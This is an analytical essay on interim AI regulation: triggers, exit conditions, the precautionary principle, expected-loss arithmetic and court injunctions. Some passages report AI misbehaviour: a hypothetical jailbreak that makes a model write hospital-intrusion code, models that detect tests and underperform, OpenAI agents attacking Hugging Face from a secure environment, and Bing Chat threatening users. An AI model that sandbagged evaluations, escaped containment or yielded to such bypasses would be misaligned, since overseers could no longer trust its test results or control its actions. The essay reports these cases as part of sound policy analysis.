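# Interim measures on AI while the risks are still disputed

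## What interim measures are and why AI risk assessments stay contested

An interim measure is a restriction or permission that an authority puts in place until it makes a final decision. For example, a court may order a party to stop doing something until the case ends, and a drug regulator may allow a medicine onto the market while its maker finishes the trials. Governments have begun to use interim measures on artificial intelligence too. In June 2026, the United States suspended two models made by the AI company Anthropic for eighteen days. In each case, the authority must decide whether to act while informed people still disagree about how large the danger is.

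### The five parts

An interim measure has five parts. The trigger is the finding or event that allows or requires it to begin. The scope is what it restricts or permits, and for whom. The duration is how long it lasts if nobody intervenes. The duty to gather evidence specifies who must find out what, and by when. The exit condition is what someone must show, or what must happen, for the measure to end.

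In a hypothetical case, two university researchers tell a national regulator that they have found a way of wording requests that gets past a popular AI model's safeguards, so that it writes working code for breaking into hospital networks. The developer confirms the flaw but calls it minor, saying that the method works about three times in a hundred and that a competent criminal could write the code without help. The regulator cannot yet tell whether the developer's assessment is right.

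The regulator's rules let it act once a second laboratory has reproduced a bypass (the trigger), and one does so within four days. The regulator then orders the developer to switch off code-writing for anonymous accounts but leaves every other use alone (the scope). The order runs for thirty days, and the regulator may renew it once (the duration). Meanwhile, the developer must hand over its records of similar requests, and an outside laboratory must test whether novices get further with the model than with a search engine (the duty to gather evidence). The order ends early if the developer's repair withstands a thousand bypass attempts or if the novices do no better with the model (the exit condition). If neither has happened by day sixty, the regulator must make a final decision on the evidence it has.

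An order's duration sets the date it expires, while its exit condition is usually a finding that would end it. An order with only an expiry date may lapse while the hospitals are as exposed as before, and one with only an exit condition can last forever if nobody is able to make the finding. Without a duty to gather evidence, the regulator may know no more after thirty days than it did at the start.

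A final decision, by contrast, rests on a finished inquiry and stands until someone reopens it. A permanent ban is one example. A provisional ban can look exactly the same to the company at first, but the regulator must still set a date for a review and carry it out. Open-ended moratoria are harder to classify because their supporters usually describe them as temporary, yet they have no date and no stated finding that would lift them. Whether a measure is interim doesn't depend on how strict it is, since an interim measure can shut a product down completely or only attach a condition to its sale.

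### Three disagreements

People who call an AI risk "disputed" may mean different things. In the hospital case, the developer and the regulator may disagree about the facts, such as how much the model helps a novice. They may agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, given how many honest programmers use the same function. Or they may disagree about whether the regulator, a court, the security services or the company itself has the authority to act.

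Evidence can settle only the disagreement over facts. Test results cannot show how many break-ins a society should accept in return for a useful tool. Somebody who can answer for that decision has to make it, and at present that is often the developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, notes that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through their own policies and practices. Some companies count only "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The invented developer's remark about competent criminals is an argument of this type. By this standard, a dangerous model can be acceptable as long as equally dangerous ones are already in circulation, and someone may reject the standard without disputing any of the measurements.

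Real disputes mix the three. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Whether a safeguard is convincing depends both on whether it works, which is a factual question, and on how much assurance the listener wants. A regulator who mistakes a dispute over acceptable risk for a dispute over facts will order tests that cannot settle it, and will then wait for an exit condition that is never met.

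### Why the facts stay in dispute

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do more directly than they measure the harm it will cause. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. A test that finds no problem may therefore mean that the model is safe or that it recognized the test.

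Risks are easier to assess in older industries. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, notes that nuclear plant analysts estimate the odds of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, and that drug trials track health indicators that researchers define beforehand. To do the same for AI and biological weapons, an analyst would need to know which steps of weapons production a model speeds up, for which kinds of attacker, and by how much. The worry is mostly about future models, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Karnofsky suspects that firm answers may come only after there are models that clearly pose the risk.

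Developers also hold much of the evidence. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and what their internal tests found, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have little reason to volunteer bad news. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the causes. The paper also quotes a legal guide that warns companies against writing about dangers, since an opposing attorney might later read the document to a jury.

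Governments can disclose just as little. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. Many of those groups cannot see developers' internal tests, so the best-documented arguments may come from people who lack the most relevant data.

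The best systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and negotiate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which such a threshold does not count. Assessors also struggle to keep up. The first edition of the safety report came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by autumn its lead writers had decided a yearly report was too slow and issued an update.

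The second edition, published in February 2026, draws on evidence published before December 2025. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, from inside a supposedly secure internal environment. The attack does not meet that definition, so it does not refute the February judgment, but it is a reason to recheck that judgment before relying on it. It also shows why the scope of a regulator's order matters, since an order that names one version of a model may restrict nothing if the developer has replaced that version by the time the test results come back.

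### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The report does not recommend a policy.

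Much of the downside of acting early comes from measures that become entrenched and outlast the reasons for them. An interim measure is supposed to reduce that downside, but it does so only if it really ends. Even then, thirty days of lost service can't be recovered, whatever the investigation finds. How likely and how grave a harm must be to justify that loss is a separate calculation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, presents a more one-sided version, in which governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act before that evidence becomes clear. The agreement between the two documents is weaker support than it looks because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

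In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards were precautionary, since nobody had shown that the models would provide such help.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. A forerunner guided German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the principle has since spread through international law in versions with very different requirements.

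The Rio Declaration, from a UN conference in 1992, is the standard example of the weak form. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further by covering any threat of harm to health or the environment and placing the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines this strong form more carefully. Under its definition, regulators should presume in favor of regulating a serious threat even when they do not fully understand it, and whoever wants to go ahead must overcome that presumption.

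In the hospital case, the weak form mostly affects the trigger, in that the regulator may act before anyone knows how much the model helps novices. The strong form also affects the exit condition, so code-writing stays off until the developer proves it safe.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) is the best-known attack on the strong form, which it rejects "because it leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids everything. Sunstein argues that people find the principle usable only because they focus on some dangers and overlook the rest. The invented order has this problem because, with code-writing off, a hospital technician working from an anonymous account loses a tool for finding security holes in the hospital's own network.

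Sachs replies that American law has shifted the burden of proof for decades without causing paralysis. Drug companies must show that their products are safe before selling them, so they study them before anyone gets hurt. By contrast, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the environmental agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before restricting a chemical, and basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in consumer goods. He adds that a regulator can account for trade-offs, for instance by asking the company to show that benefits exceed costs. He concedes that the principle does not suit every risk.

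That is a good answer where a company can meet the burden of proof, but an AI company may not be able to. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. If lifting an "interim" order requires such an assurance, the order is in effect a permanent ban. The strong form can work for AI only with a standard of proof that some honest developer could meet, such as the thousand attempts in the invented case.

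### How much evidence to demand first

Few American lawmakers have supported anything close to the strong form. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, found little mention of slowing or refusing AI as an option. The more common demand is for evidence before regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

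Casper and colleagues think that this demand for evidence defeats its purpose when taken too far. Research already leans toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies that regulation would affect produce and control much of it. A government that waits for more evidence is therefore waiting for evidence that is skewed. Casper and colleagues point to the tobacco debate of the 1960s, when opponents of regulation also called for more proof.

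Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does with food. Process regulation limits how developers go about it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. They say thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process goals, including registration of leading models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States and Britain met one each.

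AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution could distort regulatory priorities, serve as cover for protectionism and stifle innovation, and it favors rules for specific applications over general ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) summarizes similar complaints, including that regulation driven by anxiety delays useful products, and responds that rules graded by risk leave room for innovation. These objections apply most strongly to broad and lasting rules. A thirty-day limit on one function is far less burdensome than a licensing system, though a company that expects a new order every few months might fairly say that the burden adds up.

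The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose call for evidence-based policy is one of the main targets of Casper and colleagues, ask for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal". A month-long order to hand over test records involves little commitment, so it would seem acceptable to both camps. (Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to industry, which is a reason to read the article carefully but does not refute its argument.) Suspensions are harder to settle because they are substantive measures, so the argument for process rules does not apply to them, and even short ones can cost a company a lot.

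Karnofsky proposes developing risk management the way software companies develop products, by releasing an early version, labeling it preliminary and revising it often. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses the financial interest. Companies have done something like this with "if-then commitments", which are promises to add specified protections if a model reaches a specified capability. He admits that governments will find it harder. A company can revise its policy whenever it likes, but every change to a statute means another political fight, and it is difficult to take powers away from an agency that already has them. A legislature that wants a rule to be provisional therefore has good reason to specify in the first version how the rule will end.

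## How to decide whether to act before the evidence is in

An authority that has to choose before the facts are settled can still compare the expected loss from each choice. Suppose that testers suspect a flaw in an AI model. Let p be the probability that the flaw is real, and H the harm a real flaw would do during the investigation. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p × H. A measure that removes a share r of the harm but causes a loss c of its own has an expected loss of c + p × (1 − r) × H, which is the loss from the measure plus the expected harm it doesn't prevent. Compared with doing nothing, the measure reduces the expected loss by p × r × H − c, so it is worth taking when p × r × H exceeds c.

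The break-even probability is c / (r × H), the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would prevent if the flaw is real. A measure that costs 10 and would prevent 200 of harm breaks even at 5%, so the authority only has to judge whether the flaw is more or less likely than that. Judges weigh similar factors, more loosely, when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction.

The calculation has to include everyone's losses. A developer would count all of its own lost sales but only part of the damage to other people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models such a developer and assumes that it also expects less harm than the rest of society does. The developer will sometimes judge release worthwhile when society as a whole would not.

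The rule also treats a sure loss of 5 as equal to a 1% chance of losing 500. An authority that would accept a higher average loss to avoid the rare disaster, as people do when they buy insurance, can set H above its estimated value.

### A thirty-day example

Invented figures can illustrate the choice in the hospital case. If the bypass helps attackers, they will do $500 million of harm over thirty days. Switching off code-writing for anonymous accounts costs honest users and the developer $15 million and prevents 70% of the harm. Suspending the whole model costs $60 million and prevents all of it. If p is the probability that the bypass helps attackers, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 500p for doing nothing, 15 + 150p for the partial restriction and 60 for the suspension.

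| Probability that the flaw is serious | Do nothing | Partial restriction | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 18 | 60 |
| 0.06 | 30 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 75 | 60 |

The partial restriction is cheaper than doing nothing when 350p exceeds 15, which means a probability p above about 0.043. It remains the cheapest choice until p reaches 0.30, where 15 + 150p equals 60.

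If one government agency puts the probability at 0.06 and another at 0.25, they disagree by a factor of four, but both should choose the partial restriction. They can keep debating the number after they issue the order. Agencies at 0.02 and 0.40 should choose differently, with the first doing nothing and the second suspending the model, but the partial restriction is still a tolerable compromise. By their own estimates, the first agency would lose 8 by accepting it, compared with 50 for a suspension, and the second would lose 15, compared with 140 for inaction.

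Much of this agreement depends on having a middle option. If the regulator could only suspend the model or leave it alone, the break-even probability would be 60/500, or 0.12, and the agencies' estimates of 0.06 and 0.25 would fall on opposite sides of it. So if a developer can switch off one function for one group of users, the regulator can decide what to do without settling some disputes about facts. Tiered responses, which tie stricter measures to higher thresholds, use the same arithmetic.

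### Faster tests and models that nobody can recall

Now suppose the outside laboratory needs ten days rather than thirty. If harm and costs both build up evenly, the partial order costs 5 instead of 15 but guards against a third as much harm, so the break-even probability doesn't change. If the flaw proves minor, though, honest users get their tool back twenty days sooner.

The result is different if the harm would come as a single wave of attacks as soon as anonymous accounts could write code, whether that was today or the day the order ended. The order must then last until the laboratory has finished testing and the developer has repaired any flaw. If faster testing shortens the order from thirty days to ten, the order prevents the same 350 of harm at a third of the cost, and the break-even probability falls from about 4.3% to 1.4%. The agency that put the probability at 2% had no reason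 to act before, but now it does. Paying for faster testing can therefore justify acting on weaker suspicions.

The example also assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it overnight. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download them and run a copy. A regulator can still order the developer to restrict its own service, but attackers will use the copies. If the partial order prevents only 5% of the harm, its break-even probability rises from 4.3% to 60%.

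*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts models into zones by risk and finds that publishing weights matters most in the yellow zone, where developers would normally manage the risk by restricting access. Those controls stop working once the weights are public, which removes the middle option in the example. Only the model's safety training remains, and users can often remove it with a little further training.

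The time to act is therefore before publication, when much more than thirty days of harm is at stake. If the copies would stay useful to attackers for two years at the same monthly rate, H is 12,000. A month's delay that costs 60 and allows time for a test that would catch the flaw then breaks even at a probability of 0.5%. This overstates the case for delay, because it ignores the defenses hospitals would build in two years and the other models attackers could use instead.

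### The value of keeping options open

A delay before an irreversible step can be worth more than the simple rule suggests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic treatment. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, so if people may later learn how much it is worth to them, leaving it alone for now has extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that an authority gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

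Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 400 if it has a serious flaw, and that the probability of a flaw is 15%. Publishing today has a positive expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25. If the developer instead waits a month for a reliable test, at a loss of 5, and publishes only if the model passes, the expected value rises to 0.85 × 100 − 5 = 80.

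A month's delay with no test would be worth only 20, which is 5 less than publishing at once. The test adds 60 to the value of the delay, and that 60 is the quasi-option value. Investment theorists instead use the gain from waiting over committing today, which here is 55. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) sets out the relation between the two. On either definition, the value comes from running the test during the delay.

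OpenAI made a decision of this kind in July 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release of a new model's weights for more safety tests, a week before the planned date. Gizmodo (2025) quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Altman gave no new date. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point. Fortune (2025) reported the release on August 5, less than four weeks after Altman announced the delay.

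Restrictions can be irreversible too. If a suspension bankrupts a small developer, a favorable test result thirty days later will not bring the company back. In that case, option value counts in favor of holding off or choosing a restriction the company can survive.

### Why expected evidence does not always favor caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that an authority that expects to learn more about a risk should not always be more cautious in the meantime. In the paper's model, people consume a product in two periods. The product may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up from both periods. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, but one expects better research on the toxicity before the second period.

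Expecting research has two opposite effects on how much a society should consume at first. The society can later adjust its consumption to the findings, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to cut back today. But its later exposure will also vary more with the findings, and people often consume less now when their future becomes less certain, a tendency economists call prudence.

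Which effect is larger depends on v, the function that describes how much people value each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. The prospect of further research justifies more caution only if P is greater than 2A. For the standard functions with constant relative risk aversion, that requires relative risk aversion below one. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of relative risk aversion ranging from 0.1 to 100.

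In a numerical example with a square-root utility function, which meets the condition, better research cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays, initial consumption falls below 2. With a logarithmic function, better research makes no difference unless that constraint binds. With a function that implies stronger risk aversion, and without that constraint, better research raises initial consumption.

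Regulators won't measure a society's prudence before issuing a thirty-day order, and the model describes steady consumption better than a sudden attack. It still undercuts the common argument that regulators must restrict AI now because results are due next month. Pending results are not enough on their own to justify either restricting or waiting. The case for restriction becomes much stronger if next month's harm would be permanent.

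### Invented probabilities

Critics may say that nobody knows p and that the arithmetic only makes a guess look precise. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect any AI system whose probability of being sentient exceeds a threshold. An authority that cannot tell whether a system exceeds the threshold cannot be confident that it is applying the rule correctly.

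But refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a regulator that does nothing in the hospital case is acting as if the probability were below 4.3%. The rule also requires less precision than the objection implies, since the partial restriction is best across a sevenfold range of probabilities. And guesses made before any harm occurs need not be arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, and notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

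The reply has limits because H is also a guess. The best choice in the example depends on the product p × H, and the partial restriction is best when that product is between about 21 and 150. An agency whose best guesses are p = 10% and H = 500 gets a product of 50 and should choose the partial restriction. But if each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be anywhere from about 6 to 450, and any of the three choices could be right. The calculation is then mainly useful for deciding which number to investigate first.

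For some harms, such as human extinction, H may be so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify any restriction. The rule then gives little practical help, because the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. It also matters who supplies the numbers, because interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, as Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle*. If the regulator publishes its estimates of p, r, H and c along with the order, outsiders can at least challenge them and later compare them with what happened.

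### Risks that restrictions create

Sunstein objects that every choice carries some risk. This objection applies to the rule above whenever an authority counts lost money as the only harm a measure can do. Sunstein gives several psychological reasons to expect this mistake. For example, people mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they give more weight to dangers that come easily to mind.

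The best reply is to add the risks that a restriction creates to c. Suppose the hospital technicians who lose their tool for finding security holes would have used it to prevent an expected harm of 10. Then c for the partial restriction rises from 15 to 25, and the break-even probability rises from 4.3% to 7.1%. The agency that puts the probability at 6% should no longer restrict anything, while the agency that puts it at 25% still should. Sunstein's point can therefore change the decision, but the authority still has a way to decide.

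Health regulators have had to make this kind of calculation with lives at stake. In mid-March 2021, several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Germany had seen seven cases of a rare brain clot among 1.6 million vaccinated people, more than it would normally expect. Most resumed vaccinations after about a week, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*.

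*Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) lists four factors that determine how much harm suspending a vaccine does: how many people's vaccinations are delayed, how likely those people are to die if infected, how common the virus is, and how many people are waiting for a second dose. An infected, unvaccinated person in their late fifties had about a 0.3% risk of death, against 8.3% for someone over eighty, and the virus was about a hundred times as common in some European countries as in others. Two governments with the same data on blood clots could therefore make opposite decisions and both be right.

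A French modeling study, *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, compared three policies for using the vaccine between May and September 2021. It projected 38,100 hospital admissions with no restriction, 42,400 if only people aged 55 and over received the vaccine, and 45,900 if France stopped using it. In the older group, the vaccine would prevent 355 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about three from clots. Among the youngest adults, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. The age limit would protect them from that risk, but it would also lead to 4,300 more admissions than no restriction.

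It is hard to predict whether some effects of a restriction will be good or bad. Supporters of the suspensions could argue that visible caution would preserve trust in vaccines. Yet a YouGov poll that month found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. The poll doesn't show how much of that was due to the suspensions rather than the clots, but a regulator should allow for the possibility that the effects of a one-week order will last much longer than a week.

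Some harms from precautionary measures are easy to miss because they fall on people far from the original danger. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear plants stopped operating, and fossil fuels replaced them at a higher price. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that higher prices killed more people than the accident had. That comparison no longer appears in the published abstract. To judge the shutdown, the deaths from cold should be weighed against the deaths from future accidents that it prevented, not against those from the Fukushima accident itself.

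### Evidence that comes only from use

A restriction can also prevent the use that would have shown whether it was necessary. Altman made this argument for release in a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". His statement is compatible with the delay of the open-weight model, because a company that discovers a problem can withdraw a product that runs on its own servers, but not weights it has released.

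Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the decision depends on being able to withdraw a technology later. In this model, full use of a technology brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. Wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show, and full use reveals it for certain. If the authority can then withdraw the technology, allowing full use from the start is worth b − pd + δ(1 − p)b, where p is the probability of harm and δ is the weight on the second period. With b = 1, d = 10 and δ close to 1, this is positive for any p below about 18%. An authority that ignored the value of learning would allow full use only if p were below 10%.

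If the authority cannot withdraw the technology, the limit for immediate full use falls to about 5%, because starting smaller lets the authority hold back further use if harm appears. Limited use may still be worthwhile above that level. Gans contrasts this result with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which finds that society should adopt such technologies gradually. That paper assumes that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone is using the technology. The choice between the two models depends on whether a laboratory can find the harm or whether it will appear only among real users.

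In the hospital case, the outside laboratory can run its test on novices while the order is in force, but it cannot find out how many criminals would bother to use the bypass. The best reply to the objection is to choose a measure that allows enough use to learn from, and to count any lost evidence as part of c.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows release or requires a trial with a limited group of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind. In their theoretical model, the policy works even when the regulator does not know what the developer privately believes about the risk. Taxes on expected or actual harm generally do not, because a developer's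 response to a tax depends on those beliefs.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They propose a cap on how fast a developer may expand a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee across the range of developer knowledge and preferences that their model allows. If a developer stays below the cap for its own reasons, its caution also helps the public. The cap remains the regulator's best policy as events unfold, so the developer has less reason to expect a reversal. However, the cap works only if the regulator can control the technology's scale, and publishing the model's weights would remove that control.

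Limited trials are also less useful when the danger is misuse, because the first users a developer admits are usually those it trusts most. A month without incident among vetted hospital technicians is weak evidence of what anonymous attackers would do. The regulator still needs laboratory tests, or testers it pays to behave like attackers, to assess that risk.

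## Court injunctions in AI cases

A court can often restrict an AI system sooner than a regulator can. A regulator usually needs a statute first, while anyone with an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence or consumer deception, may ask a judge for a preliminary injunction (called a temporary injunction in Florida). This is an order that requires or forbids conduct until the court decides the case. Since lawsuits can take years, the ruling on the injunction may matter as much to the parties as the verdict.

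### From emergency order to appeal

In a California case from April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her. He sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). Her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. It also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to explain why the court should not then issue a preliminary injunction.

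OpenAI had already suspended the ChatGPT account of an alleged stalker. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

In the most urgent cases, a judge can issue a restraining order before the defendant has had a chance to answer. A federal order of this kind lasts at most fourteen days, and the judge can normally extend it once. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable injury would happen before the other side could be heard. In a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary, a judge set out a similar rule for a man who wanted to stop software updates that he said would destroy four autonomous AI "entities". The loss he described was immediate and permanent, but he also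 had to show a clear legal right to prevent it.

Judges usually prefer to hear from the defendant before ruling. When a woman in Hawaii asked a federal court to ban the use of AI statewide, the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

At the hearing on a preliminary injunction, both sides argue from written statements and whatever documents they have, and sometimes call witnesses. At this stage, the judge only predicts who will win the case. If the judge grants an injunction, the order must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do, because a defendant who disobeys it can be held in contempt.

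The applicant usually has to post security, which is money to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. In federal court, the judge sets the amount, and a defendant generally cannot recover more than that. But California posts no security in its own courts, and a Florida judge may excuse that state from posting any. A company that loses months of business because a state obtained a mistaken injunction may therefore receive no compensation.

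The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the trial. Appeals courts mostly defer to the trial judge's weighing of the evidence, but they can suspend the order while they consider the appeal. In August 2020, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their California drivers as employees. An appeals court suspended the order and then upheld it in October. In November, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, so the order never took effect.

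### The *Winter* test

Federal courts take their test for preliminary injunctions from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off Southern California, because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient. The Navy won mainly on the balance of hardships and the public interest, since the majority thought its need for realistic training outweighed the harm the groups described.

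Harm is irreparable when a later judgment cannot undo it. A death counts, but a lost sale usually doesn't, because the defendant can pay for it afterwards.

Many requests for an injunction fail on the first requirement, which is to show that the claim is likely to succeed. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She found it debatable whether Musk's emails with the other founders amounted to a contract, so he hadn't shown that his claim was likely to succeed. She offered an early trial instead, which shortens the period an injunction would have to cover.

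Some other courts are more flexible. California's state judges weigh the chance of success against the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Some federal appeals courts still accept "serious questions" about the merits if the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff, but Florida's courts require a substantial likelihood of success.

### A formula for mistaken orders

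The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) that a judge who has to rule early will sometimes be wrong, and should choose whichever order minimizes the expected irreparable loss from mistakes. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). The judge should grant the injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

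where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order.

Suppose a state asks a court to order a company to keep minors off its chatbot until trial. Wrongly refusing the order would do $60 million of irreparable harm, and wrongly granting it would cost the company $20 million. If the state has a 40% chance of winning, the expected cost is 0.4 × 60 = $24 million for refusing and 0.6 × 20 = $12 million for granting, so the judge should grant the order. The same is true whenever the state's chance of winning is above 20/(60 + 20), or 25%. A judge who takes "likely" to mean more than 50% would refuse, even though refusing has twice the expected cost.

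The expected-cost rule in the previous section counts the full loss from a restriction whatever the investigation finds. But Leubsdorf and Posner count the company's loss only if the company wins, because a defendant that was breaking the law had no right to those profits. Their P is the probability that the plaintiff is legally in the right, which may be low even when the product is obviously dangerous. Teenagers who would lose harmless uses of the product are not parties to the case, so a judge has to count their loss separately, as part of the public interest.

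If the plaintiff posts a bond that would cover $15 million of the company's loss, only $5 million remains irreparable, and the break-even probability falls from 25% to about 8%. A state that posts no bond should therefore need a stronger case than a private plaintiff who posts one.

Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in *American Hospital Supply*, objected to reducing an equitable judgment to an equation. Posner presented the formula as a summary of the factors judges already weighed. The formula is most useful for showing how much the result depends on whether a court strictly requires the party seeking the injunction to show that it will probably win.

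### Improbable catastrophes

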